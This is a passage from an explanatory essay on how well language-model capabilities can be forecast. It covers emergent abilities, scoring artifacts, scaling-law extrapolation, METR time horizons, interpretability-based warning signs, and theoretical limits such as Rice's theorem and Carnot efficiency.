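Some abilities did not follow such a trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so extending that trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". The loss forecast also did not show that GPT-4 would score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

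### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. By their definition, nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

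On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models got almost none of the sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Wei and colleagues did not treat these sizes as fixed thresholds, since better data might let a smaller model acquire the same ability.

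The most instructive case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be responsible, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the usual kind of architecture. It had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. The flat scores up to GPT-3 therefore reflected a limit of the models tested, not of the method.

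### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce ten tokens and gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰:

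| Probability for each token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As the model improves, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test makes the climb look even more abrupt. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each one correctly will usually get none right, and testers may conclude that it completely lacks the ability.

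Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of scoring whole answers, the sudden improvement became gradual, although the models' outputs had not changed. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

Multiple-choice tests can also create jumps. If the probability a model gives to the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues found no jump in Brier scores on tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in multiple-choice scores. They also calculated that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of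 language-model tests, appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring.

To show that a scoring rule alone could produce the effect, they then used a strict enough score to create apparent emergent abilities in image networks, where researchers had not reported any.

### What the scoring explanation leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump inside a model, but they did not show that abilities always develop smoothly. They acknowledge that the tokens in an answer are not really independent. For example, a model that forgets to carry a digit may get several digits wrong at once.

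Replacing right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured MMLU results by accuracy, by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found thresholds on MMLU and on a common-sense test when they used probabilities.

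Some thresholds have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing how the task is scored would not let a model with too few layers solve it. But the task is artificial, and the result does not show that abilities such as passing MMLU depend on the number of layers in this way.

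Abilities can also appear abruptly during a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace such changes to attention patterns in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jump at the same time. These results describe changes during training, not differences between finished models of various sizes, so they do not directly contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3.

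The practical problem remains even if the underlying change is smooth. Someone who needs a computer program needs the whole program to run, and a 95% chance of getting each token right may not be good enough. To use the smooth trend, a forecaster must find a measure that improves before the whole task succeeds. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use that improvement to predict when accuracy would rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows gradual progress. For forecasting, this question matters less than whether anyone had the finer measure in advance.

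### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Snell and colleagues tried to predict abilities that current models did not yet show when prompted. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples make it appear in weaker models still. They could therefore measure how capable a model had to be for the ability to appear with various amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolate to almost none.

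They first described accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss L reaches a threshold T, then rising in a straight line:

accuracy = base level + slope × max(T − L, 0)

They fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, on different amounts of data. A second formula related the threshold to D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

T(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

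Using the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gave a prediction for a model without fine-tuning. Larger versions of the same model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were used to test that prediction.

The method located the threshold on all four tasks they studied. They then removed the strongest small models from the data, to find out how far ahead they could predict:

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training computation |
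|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times ahead |

A prediction counted as successful if its error in the loss was no more than 0.1, though many of the errors on the four main tasks were much smaller. This margin is generous because an error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to difficult programming problems, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would need a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the existing 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

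Nobody could check the programming forecast, because Meta had not trained a larger LLaMA 2 model. One prediction on GSM8K failed, although an earlier one with less data had succeeded. Snell and colleagues contrast their lead of about four times with the 1,000 times that OpenAI achieved on HumanEval, where the small models could already solve some problems. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has or speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

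### Combining results from many public models

Training a series of models just to fit a trend is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability, so a single trend line for all their models would fit badly. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a few general abilities that the models shared.

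Researchers collected standard test scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's models of different sizes. Using a statistical method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, they found that three combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models. The first, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% on its own. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

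Within each family, the combined scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Ruan and colleagues then related success on harder tasks to these scores with an S-shaped curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of the combined scores plus a constant. Suppose z rises by 1.5 with every tenfold increase in computing power and a model starts at a 2% success rate. Three tenfold increases then raise the rate to 8%, 29% and 65%. If z rises by only 1 each time, the rate after the third increase is 29% instead of 65%. Early results can look almost equally flat in both cases, so a small error in estimating how fast z rises leads to a large error in the forecast.

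Ruan and colleagues fitted some of their curves to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used them to predict how stronger models would perform on abilities that others had described as emergent. They also reported using models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict precisely how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. But this second forecast relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which were available because the model already existed. A forecast for a future model would also require an estimate of how efficiently its developer will use computing power.

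The three combinations summarise how existing models differ on existing tests. A new training method could improve an ability that these tests hardly measure, and the old scores would then predict that ability poorly. Ruan and colleagues registered their fitted formulas in advance so that they could be checked against later models, which is a better safeguard than checking only against models already released.

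### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. A curve of the following kind describes the relation between task length and success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

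The human working time is t, the horizon is h, and b determines how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can be trusted with 16 hours of work. If b were 1, a model with that horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take people up to 4 hours, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks that take them up to about 10 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

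In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length. In June it posted figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust, so they did not settle the trend.

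The rate of progress depends heavily on where a forecaster starts the line. METR's January data give three doubling times, which lead to very different forecasts from a 16-hour horizon:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | About 3.6 times | 58 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 7 times | 112 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 17 times | 272 hours |

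The forecasts range from one and a half to nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The longest window includes more models, but it gives weight to a period when developers trained them differently. The shortest window reflects current methods better, but a few unusual models can distort it more easily. Statistics alone cannot determine which is right, because that depends on whether the recent acceleration has a lasting cause.

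Nor can a good fit rule out a limit. Suppose progress follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at K hours, while a forecaster assumes steady exponential growth. If the exponential gives e hours, the S-curve gives

e / (1 + e/K)

When the exponential reaches 16 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 160 hours is only 9% below it, and one with a ceiling of 64 hours is 20% below. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so measurement problems can easily hide a difference of this size. A year later, if the exponential grows sevenfold, it would reach 112 hours, while the S-curve with the 160-hour ceiling would reach about 66. The current data fit both curves almost equally well, and they also fit an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours.

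### What an extrapolation assumes

Engineers who extrapolate a trend often know why it should end. If a spring stretches by one centimetre for each weight added, they can predict its length with one more. They also know that too much weight will permanently deform the metal, and they can estimate that limit by studying the metal. Nobody can make a similar estimate for language models' ability to complete longer tasks, because the mechanism behind it is largely unknown.

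An extrapolation assumes that whatever produced past progress will also work on harder problems. This can be false if a model's method does not extend to those problems. For example, if short tasks require only familiar steps and long tasks require recovering from unexpected mistakes, success on short tasks may not predict success on long ones. The taxi-route models failed this way when detours forced them off their usual paths.

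Developers can also change models in ways that a trend doesn't measure. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining size and loss would have missed what DeepSeek's pretrained model gained from reinforcement learning. Trends for released products already include the effects of many such changes, so anyone extending them assumes that developers will keep finding improvements at a similar rate.

Even scaling laws for the loss have changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the earlier recommendations on model size and data to those of Hoffmann and colleagues had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 1.75 to 4, depending on the model's size. The earlier law described how the loss fell under one way of training, and a better way was available. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers established these laws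 by experiment and careful extrapolation, and that the loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on tasks.

Despite these weaknesses, forecasts from trends can be very accurate over a short range, when the training method stays the same and models already have some success on the test. They become less reliable as the range grows, or when the method changes or current models fail the test completely. Some researchers look for warning signs inside the network instead, as Howe (2026) does in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

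### Limits on what goes into a model

Computing power, text, electricity and money are easier to forecast than abilities, because people can measure them without examining the inside of a model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate the number of operations in training as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10²⁴. A run with 100 times as much computation, with parameters and tokens increased by the same factor, would have 320 billion parameters and 55 trillion tokens.

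The electricity a training run needs depends on the efficiency of the chips. If a data centre performs 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, the larger run would need about 98 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to drawing 100 megawatts for 41 days. A developer can compare this with the power available at a site. The run would need less electricity with more efficient chips, and more if some chips were idle or faulty.

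Developers can't fully make up for a shortage of text by repeating it, because each pass helps less than the last. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a formula in which the value of each further pass through the same text decays exponentially. With a decay constant of 15 passes, chosen here for illustration, four passes would be worth as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much new text. Forty passes would be worth only 15 times as much, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16 times. Developers can look for other sources, such as images or text written by models, so a shortage of human-written text need not stop progress, but it would remove one reason to expect the old trend to continue.

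Money is the firmest limit on very rapid growth. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $59 trillion after ten years, about half of what the world economy now produces annually. Spending growth would have to slow well before that. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks therefore has a strong reason to doubt that a trend driven by spending can last.

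Abilities could keep improving even if a shortage of money or electricity stopped the growth in computing power. A better balance between model size and training data cut the computing power needed by up to three quarters, and later training can greatly improve an existing model. A method could also reach its limit while money and electricity were still plentiful, if larger models kept learning the same unsuitable procedures.

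For the larger version of Olmo 3, the corrected formula predicts a fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.88. These values are only illustrative, because Olmo 3 used different data from the models in the original experiments. Even if 1.88 were exact, a forecaster could not tell from it whether the model could complete a month-long research project. The forecaster would also need evidence connecting the loss to the project, which doesn't exist because no model has yet been trained to that loss on that data.

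## Would knowing the mechanism make forecasts reliable?

Researchers have sometimes found an ability forming inside a network before its test scores improved, which a forecaster with only the scores could not have known. These cases involve small models and simple abilities. Even fully understanding how one model works would leave some questions about its limits open. In some cases, people can establish a firm limit without knowing how a particular machine works, as they have in physics.

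### How a model learns to repeat a pattern

If an unfamiliar name appears early in a text, a language model can usually complete it when it comes up again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this ability to pairs of attention heads. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions the Dursleys several times. The tokeniser splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". When the model has just read "D" and "urs" again, it completes the name in three steps:

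1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector for the token after it. The vector for the earlier "leys" therefore records that "urs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head matches the current token, "urs", against those records and attends to the earlier "leys".
3. The induction head raises the score of the token it attends to, so "leys" becomes a more likely continuation.

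The steps work for any tokens, even random ones, so the heads carry out a general procedure rather than recall a memorised list of pairs. The procedure can also cause errors. The passage uses "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter", and models got worse at predicting "Potter" once they had induction heads, because they gave more probability to "D", the start of "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability (e^0.4) late in a passage as near the beginning. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve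 fell more steeply than it did just before or after.

Few abilities change the loss so visibly, because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, for example, would change it too little to see.

The team also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. A one-layer model cannot form an induction head, because the head needs information from an earlier layer, and one-layer models showed neither the dip nor the improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that attention could match on the previous token directly, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and it comes from as few as 15 saved versions of a model across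 a whole training run.

Induction heads formed at the same time as the ability, so they could not be used to predict it, but previous-token heads formed earlier and could. Howe looked for both in Pythia, a family of open models with many published intermediate versions. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the score for previous-token attention was already 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the induction score was 0.019. In the next published version, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93.

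### Grammar and facts

BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by filling in hidden words in sentences. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained versions of it from three random starts. They tracked how well the attention heads picked out grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

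The loss dropped sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every run. At the start of the drop, the attention heads began to link grammatically related words, and the grammar scores improved only after that. The order was the same with continuous measures, so right-or-wrong scoring did not create the jump.

They then added a penalty to the loss for attending to grammatically related words:

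new loss = usual loss + λ × attention to related words

With the penalty in place throughout training, the models never developed the more complex grammatical abilities, so the attention structure was probably necessary for them, at least in this architecture. But Chen and colleagues found that among models trained from different random starts, those with more of the structure did not do better on grammar. Someone monitoring the structure could have predicted that a model's grammar would soon improve, but not how good it would become.

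Barez and colleagues describe a similar result for facts. Scores on factual knowledge stayed flat while attention circuits for recalling facts were forming, then rose quickly. They caution that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, then look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. This shows that a warning sign existed, but not whether anyone would have recognised it at the time or how often the same sign appears when no ability follows.

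### Abilities that arrive at random points

Two papers from 2026 go further. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs, which differed in their random starting values. They gave the models four simple tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Supply the last token of a string that has already appeared once |
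| Repetition in context | Complete "atten-" with "tion" after seeing the two together earlier |
| Pattern completion | Continue a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | Work out that Mary receives something if John gives it and she is the only other person mentioned |

The researchers counted a model as having an ability once it gave the right token a higher probability than any other. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy in 143,000 training steps, while all ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned sooner on average, but runs of the same size learned at very different points in training. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next.

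To find the cause, the team took the last version without the ability and the first version with it, and gave both the same text. They copied the attention pattern of one head from the later version into the earlier one, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the later version's performance. In the copying task, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the text to be copied.

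This is good evidence that the missing attention patterns were holding the ability back. The earlier version could already do most of the remaining work, although tests would have shown almost no sign of the ability. But the experiment doesn't provide a forecast, because the patterns came from a later version that a forecaster would not have yet.

The timing may also be less random than the results suggest. Baherwani and colleagues used one example for each task in their main analysis and found that a model learns different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually. Barez and colleagues cite another comparison of runs with different random starts, in which abilities appeared at similar stages, with some exceptions.

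The team then studied why some attention patterns are hard to learn, using an artificial task in which each output depends on a few of 16 input bits. When the output depended on eight bits, a small transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. It learned the task in under 1,000 steps when the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct bits. A different architecture, MLP-Mixer, also did far better than the transformer on this kind of task, though worse on another. A flat score can therefore mean that training has not found a solution the network can represent.

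### Howe's forecasts of individual runs

Howe, working alone with one consumer graphics card, tried to predict when induction would appear in a particular training run. The main experiment used 45 small transformers. Thirty had two layers and learned an artificial language with repeated passages. These thirty differed only in their random starts. The other 15 could not learn induction, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Howe included them to measure how often the method raised false alarms.

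The alarm went off when the score for previous-token attention reached 0.10. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps later, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe used 15 of the runs to set the forecast and the other 15 to test it. Each forecast was a range 300 steps wide, and all 15 were correct. Always predicting step 6,525, the middle of the full range, would have been off by up to 875 steps.

A rule based on the training loss ordered the runs just as well, but typically gave only 50 steps of notice. Measurements inside the network gave a much earlier warning, about 15% of the way from the start of the run to the event.

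Howe then fixed the rule and trained new models that had played no part in setting it. The forecasts were right in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language. Howe also tried to make the method fail, and succeeded twice:

- In a language where previous-token attention was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not learn induction. Howe fixed this by requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour as well, which produced no false alarms in those runs.
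- Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times longer, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps no longer worked. Howe replaced it with a proportion. The ability should appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, which means between steps 5,550 and 6,800 if the alarm comes at step 5,000.

The new rule was right in 5 out of 5 runs at a learning rate that Howe had not tried before. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rule that was right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts. The rule's range is also wide. Its upper end is 1.23 times its lower end, while the latest arrival in the original 30 runs was only 1.31 times the earliest.

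Howe's claim of calibrated forecasts therefore holds up for induction in very small models with artificial languages. It is more convincing than most work on warning signs because Howe carefully used blind tests and runs that could not succeed. The paper lists use on frontier models (the most capable current ones) as "not established".

### A rival claim about Pythia

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, claims to forecast when induction will appear in models trained on ordinary text. Dong fitted a constant to five Pythia models, then used it and the growth of previous-token attention to predict when induction would appear in six others. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured time, with a median error of 5%. Dong calls this a direct counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the timing is random.

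The test is much easier than it looks. Pythia's developers published versions at steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between, and Howe found that induction appeared in that gap in all five sets of Pythia models examined. Dong estimated the exact step by interpolating between published versions. If Dong's models behaved like Howe's, always guessing a step near the middle of the gap might have worked about as well. The test also cannot show whether a model's random start affects the timing, because Dong's test models differed in size or training data and were not repeated runs of one model from different random starts.

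### How far these results are from large models

Baherwani and colleagues' largest model had 410 million parameters. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is about 78 times larger, and DeepSeek-V4 is about 3,900 times larger. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

Besides size, the lack of repeated training runs is a difficulty. Howe could compare dozens of runs, while a company that trains a frontier model usually has only one. Without copies that failed to learn the ability, the company cannot measure how often an alarm would be false.

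Howe also knew what to look for, because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how induction heads operate. No one knows which internal structure would come before the ability to complete a month-long research project. To find one, researchers would probably have to study a model that already has the ability. This kind of monitoring can then help predict when another model will acquire it, but it does not reveal which entirely new abilities future models could have.

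### What the code of a chess engine does not reveal

Suppose researchers solved this problem and could explain everything inside a model. A traditional chess engine shows how much that would help their forecasts, since programmers wrote every line of it. The engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with a written formula, for instance nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Then it works backwards, assuming each side always picks its best move.

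If each chess position has 30 legal moves, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) leads to 30⁸, or about 656 billion, final positions. Engines use shortcuts to skip most of them. Still, someone who knows all of an engine's code cannot say which move it will choose in a complicated position without doing the calculation, and the practical way to do that is to run the engine.

The code does support some predictions, such as that every move will be legal. If the engine looks exactly eight moves ahead, it cannot detect a forced checkmate that takes twelve, though it might still happen to play the right move. Anyone could derive this limit from the code without watching a game, but it disappears if the user sets the engine to look twelve moves ahead.

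Developers understand their engine completely, but they have no formula for calculating its playing strength from the code. When they change the engine, they usually find out whether it has improved by having the old and new versions play thousands of games against each other.

### Rice's theorem

Understanding a program doesn't always let us forecast what it will do, and one reason is mathematical. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program's outputs have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

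The proof shows that such a method would also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs 888. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs 888. The new program outputs 888 if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

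The theorem is about methods that must work for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular one. We can tell that a program whose only instruction is to print 888 will output 888, and the trigonometry that Nanda and colleagues found in a network explains its answer to every sum it could receive.

The theorem also does not apply directly to a language model producing a single token, because the model carries out a fixed number of operations and stops, and the number of possible prompts up to a given length is finite. Someone could in principle try them all, but a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to try in practice.

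Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealised model with no limit on the number of intermediate steps it can write could, with suitable parameters, imitate an ordinary computer. Rice's theorem then rules out a general method for deciding what all such models will eventually output. Limiting the length of replies avoids this problem, but running a model may still be the quickest way to find out what it will write.

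### What further training and tools can add

A complete account of a model's parameters describes the model as it stands. An account of the Pythia models just before they learned to copy would have shown that they could not yet do it, but not that they would be able to by the next saved version. An account of DeepSeek's pretrained model would have explained its low score on competition problems. But to predict how much reinforcement learning would raise that score, researchers would also have needed to know what the training would change.

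The effect of further training can depend on the model's history. Dong trained small networks on ordinary text and then switched to a mixture with many repeated passages, from which they could learn induction. Networks that switched early enough learned it, but those that switched after about 3,000 steps did not. Their loss on ordinary text had fallen smoothly, so the usual record of training showed no problem. In related experiments, resetting the parameters that determine where attention goes restored the ability to learn in all six cases. A model that seems unable to learn something may therefore be able to learn it if trained differently.

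Tools can add abilities that aren't in the model. If a language model plays chess badly but can send each position to an engine and copy the reply, it will play as well as the engine. Researchers studying the model's parameters could learn at most whether it would use the engine properly, not how strong the engine is.

### Forecasts that need no mechanism

Knowing the mechanism is not always necessary either. Barez and colleagues describe a method for estimating the risk of rare harmful replies without needing to know what happens inside the model. Researchers look at how the most dangerous prompts in a small sample become more dangerous as the sample grows, then extend that pattern to as many as a thousand times more queries.

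Knowing what is in the training data can also support a prediction. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers removed documents about biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not learn the removed information, and it was hard to teach it to them later through fine-tuning. The researchers could expect this without tracing any circuits. However, a model with a search tool might still find the missing information.

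The best example of a limit that does not depend on mechanism comes from steam engines. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood how, and that the attempt to explain them led to the science of thermodynamics. One result was a limit on every engine that turns heat into work. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the greatest possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which the engine operates. The modern formula is

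maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the hot side is at 600 kelvin (327 °C) and the cold side at 300 kelvin (27 °C), no engine can turn more than half of the heat it takes in into work. The formula has no term for pistons, valves or the choice of fluid.

It covers engines that nobody has designed yet, for the following reason. Suppose an engine between these temperatures reached 60%. From 100 joules of heat it would produce 60 joules of work and release 40 to the cold side. An ideal engine with 50% efficiency can run backwards, as a heat pump. Driven by those 60 joules of work, it would take 60 joules from the cold side and deliver 120 to the hot side. Together, the two machines would move 20 joules from cold to hot without outside energy. Heat never flows from cold to hot by itself, so the 60% engine cannot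 exist.

Carnot himself believed that heat was an indestructible fluid. He was wrong about what heat is, and the limit still holds.

### What a comparable theory of learning would need

The proof that a transformer cannot solve certain problems in a single pass resembles Carnot's limit, since it holds for all values of the parameters. But it covers only one architecture, used in one way. A theory of learning as general as Carnot's theory of engines would have to cover every architecture and training method, including those nobody has invented yet.

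Such a theory would need a scale for ability. Work and heat are both measured in joules, but researchers have no agreed unit for how well a model can plan an experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, takes a step in this direction by defining emergence in terms of a series of models and one specified measurement. The theory would also have to state the limit in terms of quantities known before training, such as the amount of data and computing power. It would need a principle as secure as the one about heat, so that any method that beat the limit would contradict that principle. For the limit to apply to whole systems, the theory would also have to account for tools.

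Park writes that no systematic mathematical theory yet explains why some abilities appear abruptly or predicts which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale. The quantisation model, which Barez and colleagues summarise, is one candidate for part of such a theory. In this model, networks learn many separate skills, each perhaps suddenly, and the total loss falls smoothly because some skills are useful much more often than others. This would explain how sudden abilities can coexist with a smooth trend, but it doesn't identify which skills remain to be learned.

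Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is more ambitious. It starts from the fact that many different parameter values can make a network do the same thing. Around any solution there is a region of parameter values whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best one. The theory measures how quickly this region shrinks as ε gets smaller:

size of region ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. If two parameters both have to be exact, λ is 1, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the region 100 times smaller. If only one of them matters, λ is 0.5, and the region becomes only 10 times smaller. A low λ therefore means that the solution is simple, in the sense that many parameters are free to vary.

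For an idealised learner that considers all parameter values at once and weighs them by how well they fit the data, the theory predicts which solution wins after n training examples. It is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 60. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution is preferred, because the complicated one gains 100 points from its lower loss but is penalized an extra 461 for its complexity. The two are equal at about 55,000 examples, and beyond that the complicated solution is better. The learner would switch from one to the other quite abruptly, even though the amount of data grew steadily.

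This may explain why a network's behavior sometimes changes suddenly, and there is some evidence that the coefficient matters in practice. Barez and colleagues report that estimates of λ in transformers change at the same points in training as known stages of development. But researchers have found these matches only after training ended, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a change.

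The theory also describes which solution an ideal learner would prefer, but gradient descent takes small steps from one starting point and may take a very long time to reach that solution, or never reach it. Dong makes this objection when comparing the theory to a chart that shows whether water or ice is stable at a given temperature, but not how fast the water will freeze. A forecaster would also need the loss and the λ of both solutions to calculate when the switch will come, and nobody has found the second solution for an ability that no model has shown.

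## How have confident claims about the limits of language models fared?

Confident forecasts about language models have been wrong in both directions. Models have since passed most of the tests proposed by sceptics who expected progress to stall soon, while most enthusiasts who predicted human-level machines within a few years have had to push back their dates.

Selective examples can easily make either side look foolish, and people also misremember what they expected. Gwern Branwen recalls in *scaling hypothesis revisited* that when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, most readers found it disappointing because the model was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better on tests. Half a year later, the paper had won an award and researchers were saying they had predicted it all along.

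A fairer comparison uses only claims that have a date, can be checked and come with a reason. This excludes some of the most quoted claims. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, even if trained until the end of the universe. They gave reasons, but no result before then could prove them wrong.

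The claims that remain are not a random sample, because people quote claims that failed spectacularly more often than dull claims that proved right. Counting them would not show how often sceptics or enthusiasts are right, but the reasons given for them can still be compared with what happened.

### Gary Marcus and the trophies

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 and described the results in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 40 gigabytes of text, with no built-in grammar or notion of objects, space or time. Marcus therefore treated it as a test of the philosopher John Locke's view that minds learn nearly everything from experience.

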